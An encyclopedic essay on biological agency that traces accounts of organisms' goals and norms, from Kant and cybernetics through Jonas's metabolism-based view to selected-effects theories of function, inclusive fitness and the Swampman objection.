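# Biological agency: survival, reproduction and self-set norms as the goals of living things

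## What it means for a living thing to have a goal: the question up to 1968

Biological agency is the capacity of living things to act towards ends in their surroundings, and to do so well or badly. The usual example is a bacterium in water that has more sugar on one side than the other. Biologists say that the bacterium swims towards the sugar in order to feed, and that it may fail to get there, but they do not suppose that it thinks. The question of what makes such statements true, if they are true, goes back to Aristotle and now has two main answers. One grounds the goals of living things in natural selection, and the other in the continuous work an organism does to maintain itself.

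*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, moves by running, or swimming in a straight line, and tumbling, which turns it in a random new direction. It tumbles less readily when the concentration of sugar around it is rising than when it is falling. Runs up the gradient therefore tend to last longer, and over many runs the cell drifts towards the sugar without steering, although any single run may take it the wrong way.

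Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) observe in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that we might describe a bacterium as failing to move up a sugar gradient, but that it makes little sense to say a planet has failed to follow its orbit. Physics governs both the planet and the cell, so that cannot be the difference. If a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers conclude that their prediction was wrong or that they missed another body pulling on the planet. If a bacterium moves away from sugar until it starves, a biologist will say that things went badly for the bacterium, even after predicting every turn correctly.

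### Agents, goals and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start with a description they hope nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to certain goals or norms. An agent in this minimal sense need not think or be conscious. A goal is a state or outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, such as reaching the sugar. A norm is a standard by which the system's behaviour counts as success or failure. *Defining Agency* uses "goal" and "norm" interchangeably, but some later work separates them, which is useful when a system reliably homes in on a state that does it no good.

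When biologists speak of an organism's overall goal, they usually mean survival and reproduction, or else fitness, which is an organism's expected contribution to future generations. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation* (1966), the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams described selection as favouring a gene only for its average effectiveness in producing individuals that spread it into later generations. Survival matters to fitness only so far as it leads to offspring. A Pacific salmon that spawns and dies has done well in terms of fitness but not survival, and some of the answers below concern only survival. It may also be that neither is really the organism's goal. *Goal attributions in biology* asks whether statements that attribute goals to organisms are literally true, express a human bias that science should drop, or express a fiction that helps biologists think.

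This reflects a difficulty that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. No set of statements about what is the case, however large, implies a statement about what ought to be the case. A complete physical description of the bacterium would include where it went and by what mechanism, but not the claim that it should have gone somewhere else.

Barandiaran and Egbert get around the difficulty by drawing on Immanuel Kant, who looked for norms in the conditions that make a thing possible. In their example, communication by language could not exist if everybody lied all the time, so truthfulness is a norm of language. Applied to organisms, the argument would be that a bacterium must find food to exist, so finding food is a norm for it. But a snowdrift lasts only while the air around it stays cold, and nobody concludes that it has failed when it melts. The norm must therefore depend on something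 in the bacterium besides a condition of continued existence, and much of the dispute is about what that is.

Norms can also be intrinsic or derived. An intrinsic norm arises from the system's own organisation, while a derived norm holds for a system only because a designer, user or observer judges the system by it. Barandiaran and Egbert give the coffee machine as a case of derived norms. If the machine's steam nozzle stops working, a user who wants frothed milk will call the machine broken and send it for repair, while a user who drinks only black coffee will find nothing wrong. The machine is physically the same in both cases, so examining it alone could not settle whether it is broken. That depends on the design specification or on somebody's intentions. It is disputed whether a standard set by a maker can ever become the artefact's own. The bacterium has no maker or user, so if its norms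 are real, they have to come from elsewhere.

### Organisms, watches and self-steering machines

Kant compared an organism with a watch in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). The parts of a watch exist for the sake of one another, in that each wheel moves another and together they show the time. But no wheel produces another wheel. A watch does not replace missing parts or make other watches. The cause of its parts and their arrangement lies outside it, in the watchmaker, who had an idea of the whole before the parts existed.

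A tree differs on each count. It comes from another tree of the same species, and it grows by taking in foreign material and turning it into wood and leaf. Its parts also sustain one another. The tree produces the leaves, and the leaves sustain the tree, which dies if it loses them too often. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, meaning that it is both cause and effect of itself. Unlike the watch, the tree needs nobody outside it to assemble or repair it, which is a reason to treat its standards as its own.

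Kant was more cautious about what the contrast establishes than many who later took it up. He thought that human beings could not understand organisms without the idea of purpose, and that it was absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain a single blade of grass by mechanical laws. But he treated this only as a rule for investigating nature. He held that an investigator has to speak of a tree's purposes, but he left open whether the tree has any.

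A century and a half later, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that purpose was an observable property of some machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts that Wiener and Bigelow had tried during the Second World War to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the action of a system that reduces the gap between its current state and a goal. In a short essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object only by its inputs and outputs, leaving aside its inner structure, and to classify what it does.

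They classify behaviour in narrowing steps. Behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. It is active when the object itself supplies the energy, and active behaviour is purposeful when it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. A roulette wheel does not qualify, because it was designed to have no purpose. A clock does not qualify either, because its movement, though orderly and designed for a purpose, does not tend to any final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does qualify, and the essay calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

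"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "teleology", a word that traditionally means explanation by goals, for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. At each moment the machine registers its error, the difference between its position and the goal's, and the error drives a correction that makes the next error smaller. The torpedo, for example, turns towards the ship by an amount that depends on how far off course it is. The error exists before the correction and causes it in the ordinary way, so the future does not have to act on the past. An amoeba moving towards a source of stimulation belongs to the same class as the torpedo. A cat chasing a mouse also anticipates its movement, running towards where the mouse is about to be.

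Feedback can also explain how a machine fails to reach its goal. If the corrections are too strong, the machine overshoots, receives a larger error signal from the other side, and swings more and more widely until it misses the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. Such a patient seems normal at rest. When he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings back and forth more and more widely as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills.

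The proposal's great merit is that it makes goal-directedness respectable and open to experiment in both animals and machines. Its weakness is in the words "may be interpreted". The paper concedes that its definition is relatively vague, and it describes the goal as the final state that someone interprets as the purpose. It also uses "intrinsic" in a weaker sense than the later discussion does. Pursuing a target is intrinsic to how the torpedo works but not to how a gun works, since a gun can be fired at random. But the torpedo blows itself up when it reaches its goal. The standard by which this is a success belongs to the navy that launched it, and nothing in the torpedo would be different if the navy had aimed it at the wrong ship.

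### Essential variables and the region of survival

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby looked further into where the standard comes from. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a nervous system that obeys mechanical laws can learn to behave better, so he had to define "better". He rejected as useless the suggestion that behaviour is adaptive when the animal responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" can only mean doing what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

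His own definition rests on essential variables, his term for quantities, such as body temperature, that are closely tied to survival and to one another. A man will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, but cutting his hair from four inches to one is a trivial change. The observer can identify the essential variables by experiment rather than by taste, displacing each variable and watching whether the animal returns to its former course or deviates further until it has become something very different. Survival, in these terms, means that no essential variable goes outside its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within those limits.

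One of Ashby's examples, the concentration of glucose in the blood, draws on the physiologist Walter Cannon's idea of homeostasis, the maintenance of steady conditions inside the body. The concentration should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls below about 0.07 per cent, the body releases adrenaline and the liver responds by converting its reserves into glucose; the animal also grows hungry and eats. If it rises too far, insulin causes the liver to remove glucose from the blood, and the kidneys excrete some of the rest. Eating thus also helps hold a variable steady, and Ashby saw no break between processes inside the body and behaviour outside it. For example, a kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk into it or sit too far away to get warm. An experienced cat settles at the distance that keeps its skin at a moderate temperature, and moves when the fire burns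 up or dies down. The cat's behaviour is better than the kitten's by a standard that does not depend on an observer's opinion.

Barandiaran and Egbert illustrate the definition with two variables, food and water. Let *F* be the amount of food in an animal's body and *W* the amount of water, and let each possible state of the animal be a point on a plane with *F* along one axis and *W* along the other. The points at which the animal can live form the viable region. In the simplest case this is a rectangle, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, but it has another shape if the limits depend on each other. As the animal uses up its reserves, its point drifts towards the corner where both quantities are low. Eating moves the point along the *F* axis, and drinking moves it along the *W* axis. The animal survives for as long as the path (*F*(*t*), *W*(*t*)) stays inside the region.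 What it ought to do at a given moment, in the sense of what will keep it alive, therefore depends on where its point is. An animal with plenty of water and almost no food is close to the lower limit for food and ought to eat, because drinking will not move it away from that limit.

By the same reasoning, swimming up the gradient counts as a success for the bacterium because it keeps the cell's reserves above the lower limit. This improves on the account of the torpedo because the limits are facts about the organism's physiology, which an observer can discover or get wrong.

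Ashby's definition is nevertheless too wide, because it covers things that are not alive, and too narrow, because it leaves out reproduction. He held that adaptive behaviour is the behaviour of a stable system, and he introduced stability with the example of a thermostat, which also returns to its range after a disturbance. In support he quoted the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who wrote that every material system, whether a stone or an animal, exists only so long as its internal forces balance the forces acting on it. If survival is only this balance, then stones have norms too. Ashby also reproduced a classification of animal behaviour that had a heading for behaviour that maintains the race, but he set that heading aside. By his criterion, a mother animal who starves herself to feed her young behaves badly. He saw that the criterion might not cover everything people value, and asked whether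 the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was really the better adapted of the two. He admitted that the question was hard to answer, and restricted his claim mainly to simpler creatures.

### Ends without foresight

The next proposal came from evolutionary biology and centred on reproduction. Talk of purpose had a bad reputation in that field. In the early twentieth century the embryologist Hans Driesch had explained the development of embryos by a special non-physical agency, and other writers had claimed that evolution as a whole was striving towards a goal. Biologists who rejected both ideas still had to describe animals' organs and behaviour, which looked very much as if they served ends.

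In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested, in a passage Hennig quotes, calling all end-directed systems "teleonomic". The term was meant to let biologists recognise and describe end-directedness without implying that the end itself brings about the process leading to it. Pittendrigh attributed that idea to Aristotle, rather unfairly, since Aristotle had distinguished what a thing is for from what produces it. Pittendrigh himself explained end-directedness by natural selection. Ancestors of the bacterium that swam straight for longer when the sugar increased left more descendants, so present bacteria do the same, and neither a bacterium nor a designer had to foresee that this would lead to food.

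The word gave biologists a way to talk about goals, and leading evolutionists adopted it, though *Goal attributions in biology* notes that they did not all define it the same way. It did not settle what makes something count as a failure. Selection explains why the cell's mechanism exists, but it is a further claim that the cell ought to do what the mechanism did in the cell's ancestors. Philosophers later argued for that claim in the selected-effects account, which takes a trait's function to be the effect for which past selection favoured it.

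### Norms that an organism sets for itself

The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem had meanwhile approached the same problem through illness. According to Barandiaran and Egbert, he rejected the definition of a healthy organism as one near the average for its kind, and denied that deviation from a population mean was even a valid starting point for studying disease. A resting pulse of forty beats a minute, for example, is far from average, but it may belong to a patient with a failing heart or to an endurance athlete. A doctor can't distinguish the two by comparing them with the average, and has to ask how well each individual lives with that pulse. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein had already concluded that the only relevant norm is one that takes the individual as its measure.

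Canguilhem's lasting contribution was to distinguish establishing a norm from following one. A thermostat follows a norm when it holds a room at twenty degrees, but the person who set the dial established it. Canguilhem wrote that life is a normative activity in the full sense, meaning that it establishes norms. The definitions of purpose by feedback and by stability describe only how a system keeps to a standard that already exists. Canguilhem's claim that organisms establish standards is much stronger, but he did not describe a process by which they could do so, and without one the claim is hard to test.

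The philosopher Hans Jonas looked for the process in metabolism. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he argued that feedback could not amount to purpose and that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it. However refined its link between sensing and steering, it has no purpose of its own, because nothing is at stake for it in whether it hits. An animal also senses and moves, but out of need. Jonas traced this need to a difference in how the two exist. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or switched off, but an organism has to keep going in order to exist.

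An organism constantly breaks down and replaces the material it consists of, so it cannot remain the same individual by being made of the same matter, as a stone does. Its form lasts, but only because it keeps taking in new matter and building it into itself. It can do without any particular bit of matter but always needs a new supply. In a 1968 essay on the biological foundations of individuality, in a passage that Barandiaran and Egbert quote, Jonas wrote of the organism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". On his account, goals enter nature where a thing must do something to go on existing and may fail to do it. The bacterium's first goal is to go on existing, and it needs sugar because of that goal.

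This is an answer to the snowdrift example. A bacterium's continued existence depends on what it does, whereas cold air preserves a snowdrift, which does nothing to keep the air cold. This dependence also explains why Pavlov's stone has no norms, since the stone persists by inertia and not through anything it does.

In the 1968 essay, Jonas also argued that the norm belongs to the living thing itself. An artefact, he argued, gets its identity from people, so a heap of parts is one clock because someone remembers and treats it as one. Those people cannot get their own identity in the same way, because that would require further people to grant it, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues quote his conclusion that the identity of a living thing is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". If he is right, success and failure can belong to the bacterium itself, even before anyone observes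 it.

The claim that an organism exists only while it keeps itself going fits badly with dried bacterial spores, which can lie for years with hardly any metabolism and then revive. The spawning salmon is also a difficulty for the argument, because its effort goes into reproduction rather than its own survival. And a follower of Hume can accept every fact about metabolism and still ask why ceasing to exist should be bad for a bacterium when it isn't bad for a snowdrift. Jonas replied by appealing to the observer's own life. He suggested that a god who was a pure mathematician would see an organism only as a pattern that matter passes through, as water passes through a wave, and would miss its concern for existence, which people recognise because they are alive themselves. He may be right, but his reply is close to the human bias that biologists had wanted to remove, and it gives them nothing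 to measure. Barandiaran and Egbert accept much of Jonas's view but concede that it is far from scientific modelling and that words such as "need" and "identity" still lack a precise meaning.

By 1968, biologists and engineers could describe the pursuit of a goal in detail, but two questions remained open. The first was whether the norm comes from the history of selection that produced the bacterium's swimming or from what the bacterium must do now to keep existing. The second was whose norm it is. Selection acts over a lineage and favours the spread of genes, so a standard drawn from its history may not belong to the individual cell going hungry.

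## Goals set by natural selection, from 1964 on

Evolutionary accounts attribute goals both to the parts of an organism and to the whole. Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, and they usually take fitness to be what the whole organism is trying to achieve. From the 1970s on, philosophers developed the claim about parts into the selected-effects account. The claim about whole organisms is harder to defend. It owes much to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who in 1964 changed what biologists count towards an organism's fitness.

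### What the heart is for

In his 1973 article "Functions", the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. The heart's thumping noise is useful, since doctors diagnose illness by listening to it, but only pumping blood is the heart's function, because pumping explains why animals have hearts and thumping does not. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, credits the article with redirecting the whole debate, although Amundson and Lauder find hints of the idea in earlier work by the biologists Francisco Ayala and George C. Williams.

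The philosopher Christopher Boorse pointed out in 1976 that Wright's two conditions are too broad. Suppose that a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak meets both conditions, since it is still there because it releases gas and the gas is a result of the leak, but nobody would say that the leak is for releasing gas. Wright also refused to read the word "because" as a statement about the past, so that an animal might have a heart now because hearts pump now. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) objects that he never explained how a fact about the present could cause something else to be the case at the same moment.

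Ruth Millikan's own definition, first given in a 1984 book, is historical. Roughly, an item has a proper function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists partly because they did. Some ancestral animals had hearts that pumped blood, which helped them survive and breed, and so helped spread the genes that build hearts. Animals alive today inherited copies of those genes, so their hearts exist partly because earlier hearts pumped. Earlier hearts also thumped, but thumping is not a proper function because it did nothing to spread the genes. The leak in the hose has no proper function either, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks.

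A second clause of Millikan's definition covers new things that an inherited device produces. A flounder can change its skin pattern to match a seabed unlike any its ancestors met. No earlier fish had that exact pattern, but the mechanism that produced it has the function of hiding the fish, and the pattern derives its function from that mechanism. Millikan extends this clause to learned behaviour, and her definition also covers words, customs and artefacts.

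The definition's main advantage is that it covers hearts that do not work. The philosopher Robert Cummins had proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, regardless of history. Millikan agrees that scientists often explain systems this way. But on Cummins's view clouds arguably have the function of making rain, although they have no purpose. The view also allows a part only those functions it can perform, so a diseased heart that cannot pump would not have pumping as its function and could not be failing at it.

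For Millikan, descent puts the diseased heart under the same standard as healthy ones. It comes from a line of hearts that pumped, and it exists because they pumped, so pumping is its function even if it never pumps. Resemblance cannot set the standard, because a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one. Nor can what usually happens, since quite possibly most mating displays fail to attract a mate, though that is their function. The same reasoning separates a bacterium from a planet. The bacterium inherited its way of running and tumbling from cells that found food by it, so the mechanism has failed if it leaves the bacterium to starve near a supply of sugar. A planet's orbit is not a copy of earlier orbits that did anything, so it has no function.

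A theorist who relies on what a thing tends to do at present must also specify the conditions, since a mouse tends to run from a cat, but not under water or after eating cyanide. Millikan concludes that the relevant conditions are something like those in which running away actually helped earlier mice to survive. Average conditions are the wrong standard because they depend on where most mice happen to be. In her example, if somebody tossed every mouse except one called Amos into outer space, average mouse conditions would be those of outer space, where Amos would mainly tend to explode. The best conditions are also the wrong standard, because the best world for a mouse has no cats in it.

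William Harvey discovered the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so Wright, Boorse and others objected that "function" could not mean an effect of selection. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they use the word. People recognised water before chemists discovered that it is H2O, and she offers her definition as a discovery of the same sort. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, agrees that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it, but thinks it a mistake to defend this by giving up the analysis of concepts. She holds that the relevant concept is that of present-day biologists, so Harvey's ignorance of selection does not matter.

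Neither version bridges the gap Hume described between "is" and "ought". "The heart ought to pump" becomes a statement about ancestry, which biologists can test, but someone may accept the whole history and still not see why pumping is good for anyone. Selection has even favoured some effects that harm the organism. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that disrupt sperm production. *Goal attributions in biology* explains that these males produce no sperm with a Y chromosome and far fewer viable sperm in total, and that the trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome. If a function is any effect for which selection favoured a trait, then the function of these genes is to kill sperm, and they malfunction when the fly is fully fertile.

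Karen Neander's full definition avoids this result. As Buller quotes it, a part's proper function is what parts of its type did to contribute to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, thereby causing selection of the genotype. Inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure, counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. Killing sperm did not contribute to the inclusive fitness of ancestral flies, so it is not a proper function. But this definition makes the standard for a part depend on a standard for the whole organism.

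### Treating the organism as an agent

A stag's antlers have a function, but only activities and the organisms that carry them out have goals. Okasha (2018), in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, uses the term "agential thinking" for the habit of describing an organism as an agent with a goal, such as surviving or reproducing, and its evolved traits as strategies for reaching that goal. Biologists say, for example, that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. A bee's nervous system is far too simple for such a wish. The statement is a metaphorical explanation of why the behaviour evolved, not of the mechanism that produces it.

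Samir Okasha argues in *Goal attributions in biology* that the goal metaphor, unlike the statement that egg-eating has a function, describes the whole organism. It therefore requires the organism to have what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits must have evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness. Finding food, keeping warm and mating can then count as steps towards that goal. Functions do not require this unity, because a trait can have a function even if it works against the others.

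Organisms sometimes lack unity of purpose. In one of Okasha's examples, a fruit fly's mating behaviour promotes its reproduction while the genes on its X chromosome reduce it. In another, an ant is infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, which has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a grazing sheep is more likely to swallow it. By day the ant forages in ways that serve its own fitness, so a biologist who assumes that all of its behaviour serves one goal will misunderstand it. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, and a biologist could explain the killing, but not as serving the mouse's goal of leaving surviving offspring.

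These cases are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes. Normally, each of an organism's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of ending up in any given egg or sperm. Neither copy can then gain on the other by interfering with the process, so a gene spreads mainly by helping the whole organism reproduce. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha takes organisms, rather than genes or groups, as the primary biological agents because organisms generally have this unity. He claims only that agential thinking captures a real pattern, and philosophers dispute whether calling that pattern agency explains anything further. The pattern exists only to the extent that selection has suppressed conflict, so whether an organism has a single goal is an empirical question.

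### How survival and reproduction compare

Survival and reproduction do not count equally in natural selection, as a calculation in Brown University course notes on life histories shows. The calculation compares two imaginary genotypes with the same chances of survival, one of which starts to breed a year later than the other.

| Age | Chance of living to this age | Young at this age, early breeder | Young at this age, late breeder |
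|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected young in a lifetime | | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The expected number of young in a lifetime is the chance of reaching each age times the number of young produced at that age, added up over all ages. The late breeder survives as well as the early breeder but leaves about half as many offspring, because it often dies before its most productive years. In this example, the early breeder would replace the late one.

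In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole asked how many offspring an adult's survival is worth. He compared an annual, which breeds once and dies, with a perennial, which may live to breed again. Let *B* be the number of seeds a plant produces in a year, *c* the chance that a seed survives to produce seeds itself a year later, and *p* the chance that an adult survives to the next year. An annual leaves *cB* plants in the following year. A perennial leaves the same number of young plants and may also survive itself, so its expected contribution is *cB* + *p*.

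Cole ignored the difference between seed and adult survival. If every seed and every adult survives, *c* and *p* both equal 1, and the perennial's advantage is a single plant. Cole called becoming perennial "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size" (quoted in Gleeson 1987, *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*). Producing one extra seed seems much easier than surviving the winter, so the existence of perennials became a puzzle.

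Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved much of the puzzle by letting adults and seeds have different chances of surviving the year, *p* and *c*. If the perennial produces *B* seeds and the annual produces *x* more, the two grow equally fast when *c*(*B* + *x*) = *cB* + *p*, which gives *x* = *p*/*c*. With *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1, the annual needs 8 extra seeds, not one. If *B* = 10, the perennial multiplies by 1.8 a year, while an annual with 11 seeds multiplies by only 1.1. After ten years, a hundred of the perennials would have become about 35,700 plants, and a hundred of the annuals about 260.

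The ratio *p*/*c* is in effect the number of offspring that would make up for an adult's death, and it varies with habitat. In a desert where adults, like seeds, have only a 0.1 chance of surviving the year, it falls to one seed. This agrees with the observation in the Brown University notes that many desert plants are annuals, while perennials are common in the tropics. The calculation assumes that every year is alike and that perennials do not age. Hastings and Caswell (1979), in *Role of environmental variability in the evolution of life history strategies*, found that variation between years reverses some predictions of earlier theory. Zeineddine and Jansen (2009), in *To Age, to Die*, found that breeding once has the further advantage of allowing populations to evolve faster.

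None of these refinements makes survival a goal equal to reproduction. The term *p* adds to growth only because the surviving adult produces seeds again. If perennials became sterile after their first season, they could live for centuries without adding anything to the long-run growth of their line. By the standard of fitness, therefore, the Pacific salmon is not sacrificing one goal for another when it turns its digestive tract and much of its muscle into eggs. Selection also cannot remove a gene that kills its carriers at eighty if they have all stopped reproducing by then, unless the old still help their relatives.

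### Counting the offspring of relatives

Hamilton's 1964 papers explained how selection could favour an animal that gives up its own reproduction to help another. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread through their offspring. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours the helping when *rb* > *k*, where *b* is the number of additional offspring the recipient has because of the help, *k* is the number the helper gives up (biologists usually write *c*), and *r* is the relatedness of the two, which is 1/2 for full brothers.

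Suppose a bird could either raise two young of its own or help its full brother raise five more than he would have raised alone. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than the two it gives up by helping, so selection favours helping. If the help produced only three more young, *rb* would be 1.5, and selection would favour breeding. Counting gene copies gives the same answer. Each of the helper's own young has a 1/2 chance of carrying a particular gene of the helper's, and each of its brother's young has a 1/4 chance. On average, two young of its own would carry one copy, and five nephews and nieces would carry 1.25.

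Inclusive fitness also explains why honeybee workers eat each other's eggs. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. A worker has a relatedness of 1/4 to the queen's sons, 3/8 to the sons of a full sister and only 1/8 to the sons of a half-sister. Because a honeybee queen mates with many males, most workers are half-sisters, so a worker is on average less closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. A worker that removes other workers' eggs and leaves no young of her own does well by the standard of inclusive fitness, although she fails at least the reproductive part of the standard of survival and reproduction.

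Some biologists have claimed that selection makes organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness. Alan Grafen tried to give this claim a mathematical basis in what he called the formal Darwinism project. In a 2007 report on the project, quoted in *Goal attributions in biology*, he described an organism's observable traits as an instrument it wields "in pursuit of a maximand", the quantity to be maximised. His proofs connect the equations for changes in gene frequency with the theory of optimal choice. They show, for example, that if every individual already does as well as it could, no available alternative would spread by selection.

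Such a proof does not show that populations reach this condition, and some cannot. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none, but people with two copies have a serious disease. Selection cannot give everyone exactly one copy, because when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children have two and another quarter have none. Gardner (2019) replies to such objections that biologists who reason about optimal traits need not believe that any trait is at its optimum. They assume optimality to derive predictions they can test, but they must specify the agent and its goal.

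Social behaviour makes it harder to say what an organism's goal is. In its simple form, Hamilton's rule assumes that costs and benefits add up, so that a second helper at the nest contributes as much as the first, but often it doesn't. Laurent Lehmann, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2015), in *Does Evolution Lead to Maximizing Behavior?*, modelled social interactions in a population divided into local groups and found no simple, general quantity that individuals would appear to maximise. In the model, selection maximised the success of a gene over many generations. When selection was weak, however, individuals did behave as if maximising a weighted sum of their own and others' gains. Samuel Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that there is no general proof that organisms act as if maximising inclusive fitness, but defend the idea as an approximation that biologists can't do without. An approximation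 may be enough for field research, but it is an odd basis for the view that every organism literally has one goal, because in some circumstances there would be no fact about what the goal is.

### Goals that stand in for fitness

An organism that selection has shaped to promote its fitness need not pursue fitness. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in the early 1990s that organisms carry out inherited adaptations rather than maximise fitness. No animal can sense how many descendants it will have. Selection can only favour responses to things that the animal can sense and that were correlated with reproduction in the past.

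In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of a large brown beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, were trying to mate with beer bottles discarded by roadsides in Western Australia. The bottles were shiny and brown, with rows of small bumps that resembled the texture of a female's wing covers. Anyone who predicted that the beetles would do whatever maximised their fitness would have been wrong. The bacterium *E. coli* makes similar mistakes. The biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that it swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, including D-fucose, which resembles the sugar galactose.

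On the selected-effects account, the beetle's mating behaviour has the function of fertilising eggs and has failed to do so. But a beetle that has found a brown, shiny, bumpy object has reached the goal of its search, so the function and the goal differ. Wright's 1973 example of this difference was freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant. Experimenters can show this by changing the light artificially. Wright took constant light to be the goal of the movement and a constant supply of oxygen to be its function. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that a behaviour's function may be something that merely accompanies its goal.

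If function does not settle what the goal is, an evolved program might. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that such a program, mainly in the genes, encodes the endpoint of a behaviour and guides the organism towards it. This would explain how a salmon can be heading for its home stream even after the stream has dried up and can no longer provide feedback. Okasha objects that genes respond constantly to their surroundings and are not a fixed set of instructions. He suggests that a goal-directed system may instead contain an inner state that represents the goal, and that this does not require consciousness. Such a state is plausible in a salmon that has learned the smell of a stream. But *E. coli* compares the chemical concentration around it now with that of a few seconds earlier, and this comparison does not obviously involve anything that represents food, let alone fitness.

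Fitness seems best understood as a summary of why an organism has the goals it has. The organism itself pursues more immediate things, such as rising sugar or a brown surface. As long as these still accompany food and mates, a biologist can treat the organism as if it were pursuing fitness and usually be right. When the surroundings change, the two descriptions give different predictions, and the beetles behave as Tooby and Cosmides's account predicts.

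### A creature without a history

In a 1987 paper, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Davidson was concerned with whether Swampman could have thoughts or mean anything by its words, but the story is also an objection to the selected-effects account. Swampman's heart pumps just as Davidson's did, but on that account it has no function because Swampman has no ancestors.

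Millikan accepts this consequence. In her version, an accident assembles a double of the reader. Pumping is not the function of the double's heart, and its scratching is not for relieving an itch. She compares the double with fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In the actual world, nothing nearly so complex and well adapted has ever arisen without a history of selection. Such complexity is therefore a reliable sign of purpose, but it does not make something purposeful, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign that a liquid is acidic but does not make it acidic. She also denies that anything in the double could be defective, since there is no standard from which it could depart.

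Neander defends the same verdict without dismissing people's judgements about such cases. She argues that biologists have to ask about the selection that produced an appendage to find out what it is for. Suppose that the accident had created an animal with two feathered flaps too weak to lift it off the ground. Biologists could find out whether the flaps were defective wings or working display organs if the animal had ancestors, but without ancestors there would be no fact to find.

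Her argument works well for the flaps but less well for an accidental copy of a bacterium. Such a cell would swim towards sugar, use it to repair itself, and die if it found none. It is strange to say that nothing would go wrong if this cell starved, but that something would if the ordinary cell next to it did. After a few generations its descendants would have functions, because selection would have acted on them, even if they worked exactly as it did. The problem also arises in real organisms. The first cell to carry a useful new mutation benefits at once, but the new trait has no selected function until that benefit has helped to produce copies.

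A defender can answer that biologists need a history-based notion of function for some purposes even if they use another for others. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, concedes that a part's selected function, which depends on its history, does not itself cause anything in the working of a body. But she argues that physiologists need a notion of normal function to explain how a complex system operates, and that selected functions can provide it. Physiologists do describe a normal heart before they describe a particular patient's. But that description sets a standard for a type of part, and the standard may not show what is good or bad for the individual.

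### Whether the standard belongs to the individual

Millikan's general defence of appealing to history also bears on the complaint that a standard drawn from ancestry belongs to the lineage and not to the individual. She thinks people resist this appeal because they model purpose on conscious intention and assume that what someone intends must be fully present to their mind. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that what a speaker means by a word depends partly on the speaker's relations to the outside world. If so, she sees no reason to exclude relations to the past. One might add that a fact about an individual can depend entirely on earlier events, as being somebody's daughter does.

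This is a good answer to the objection that a historical norm cannot apply to the individual. It is less convincing against the objection that the individual may have nothing at stake in meeting the norm. A salmon can die after spawning, and a worker bee can die from stinging an intruder, even though their parts have functioned as selection shaped them to.

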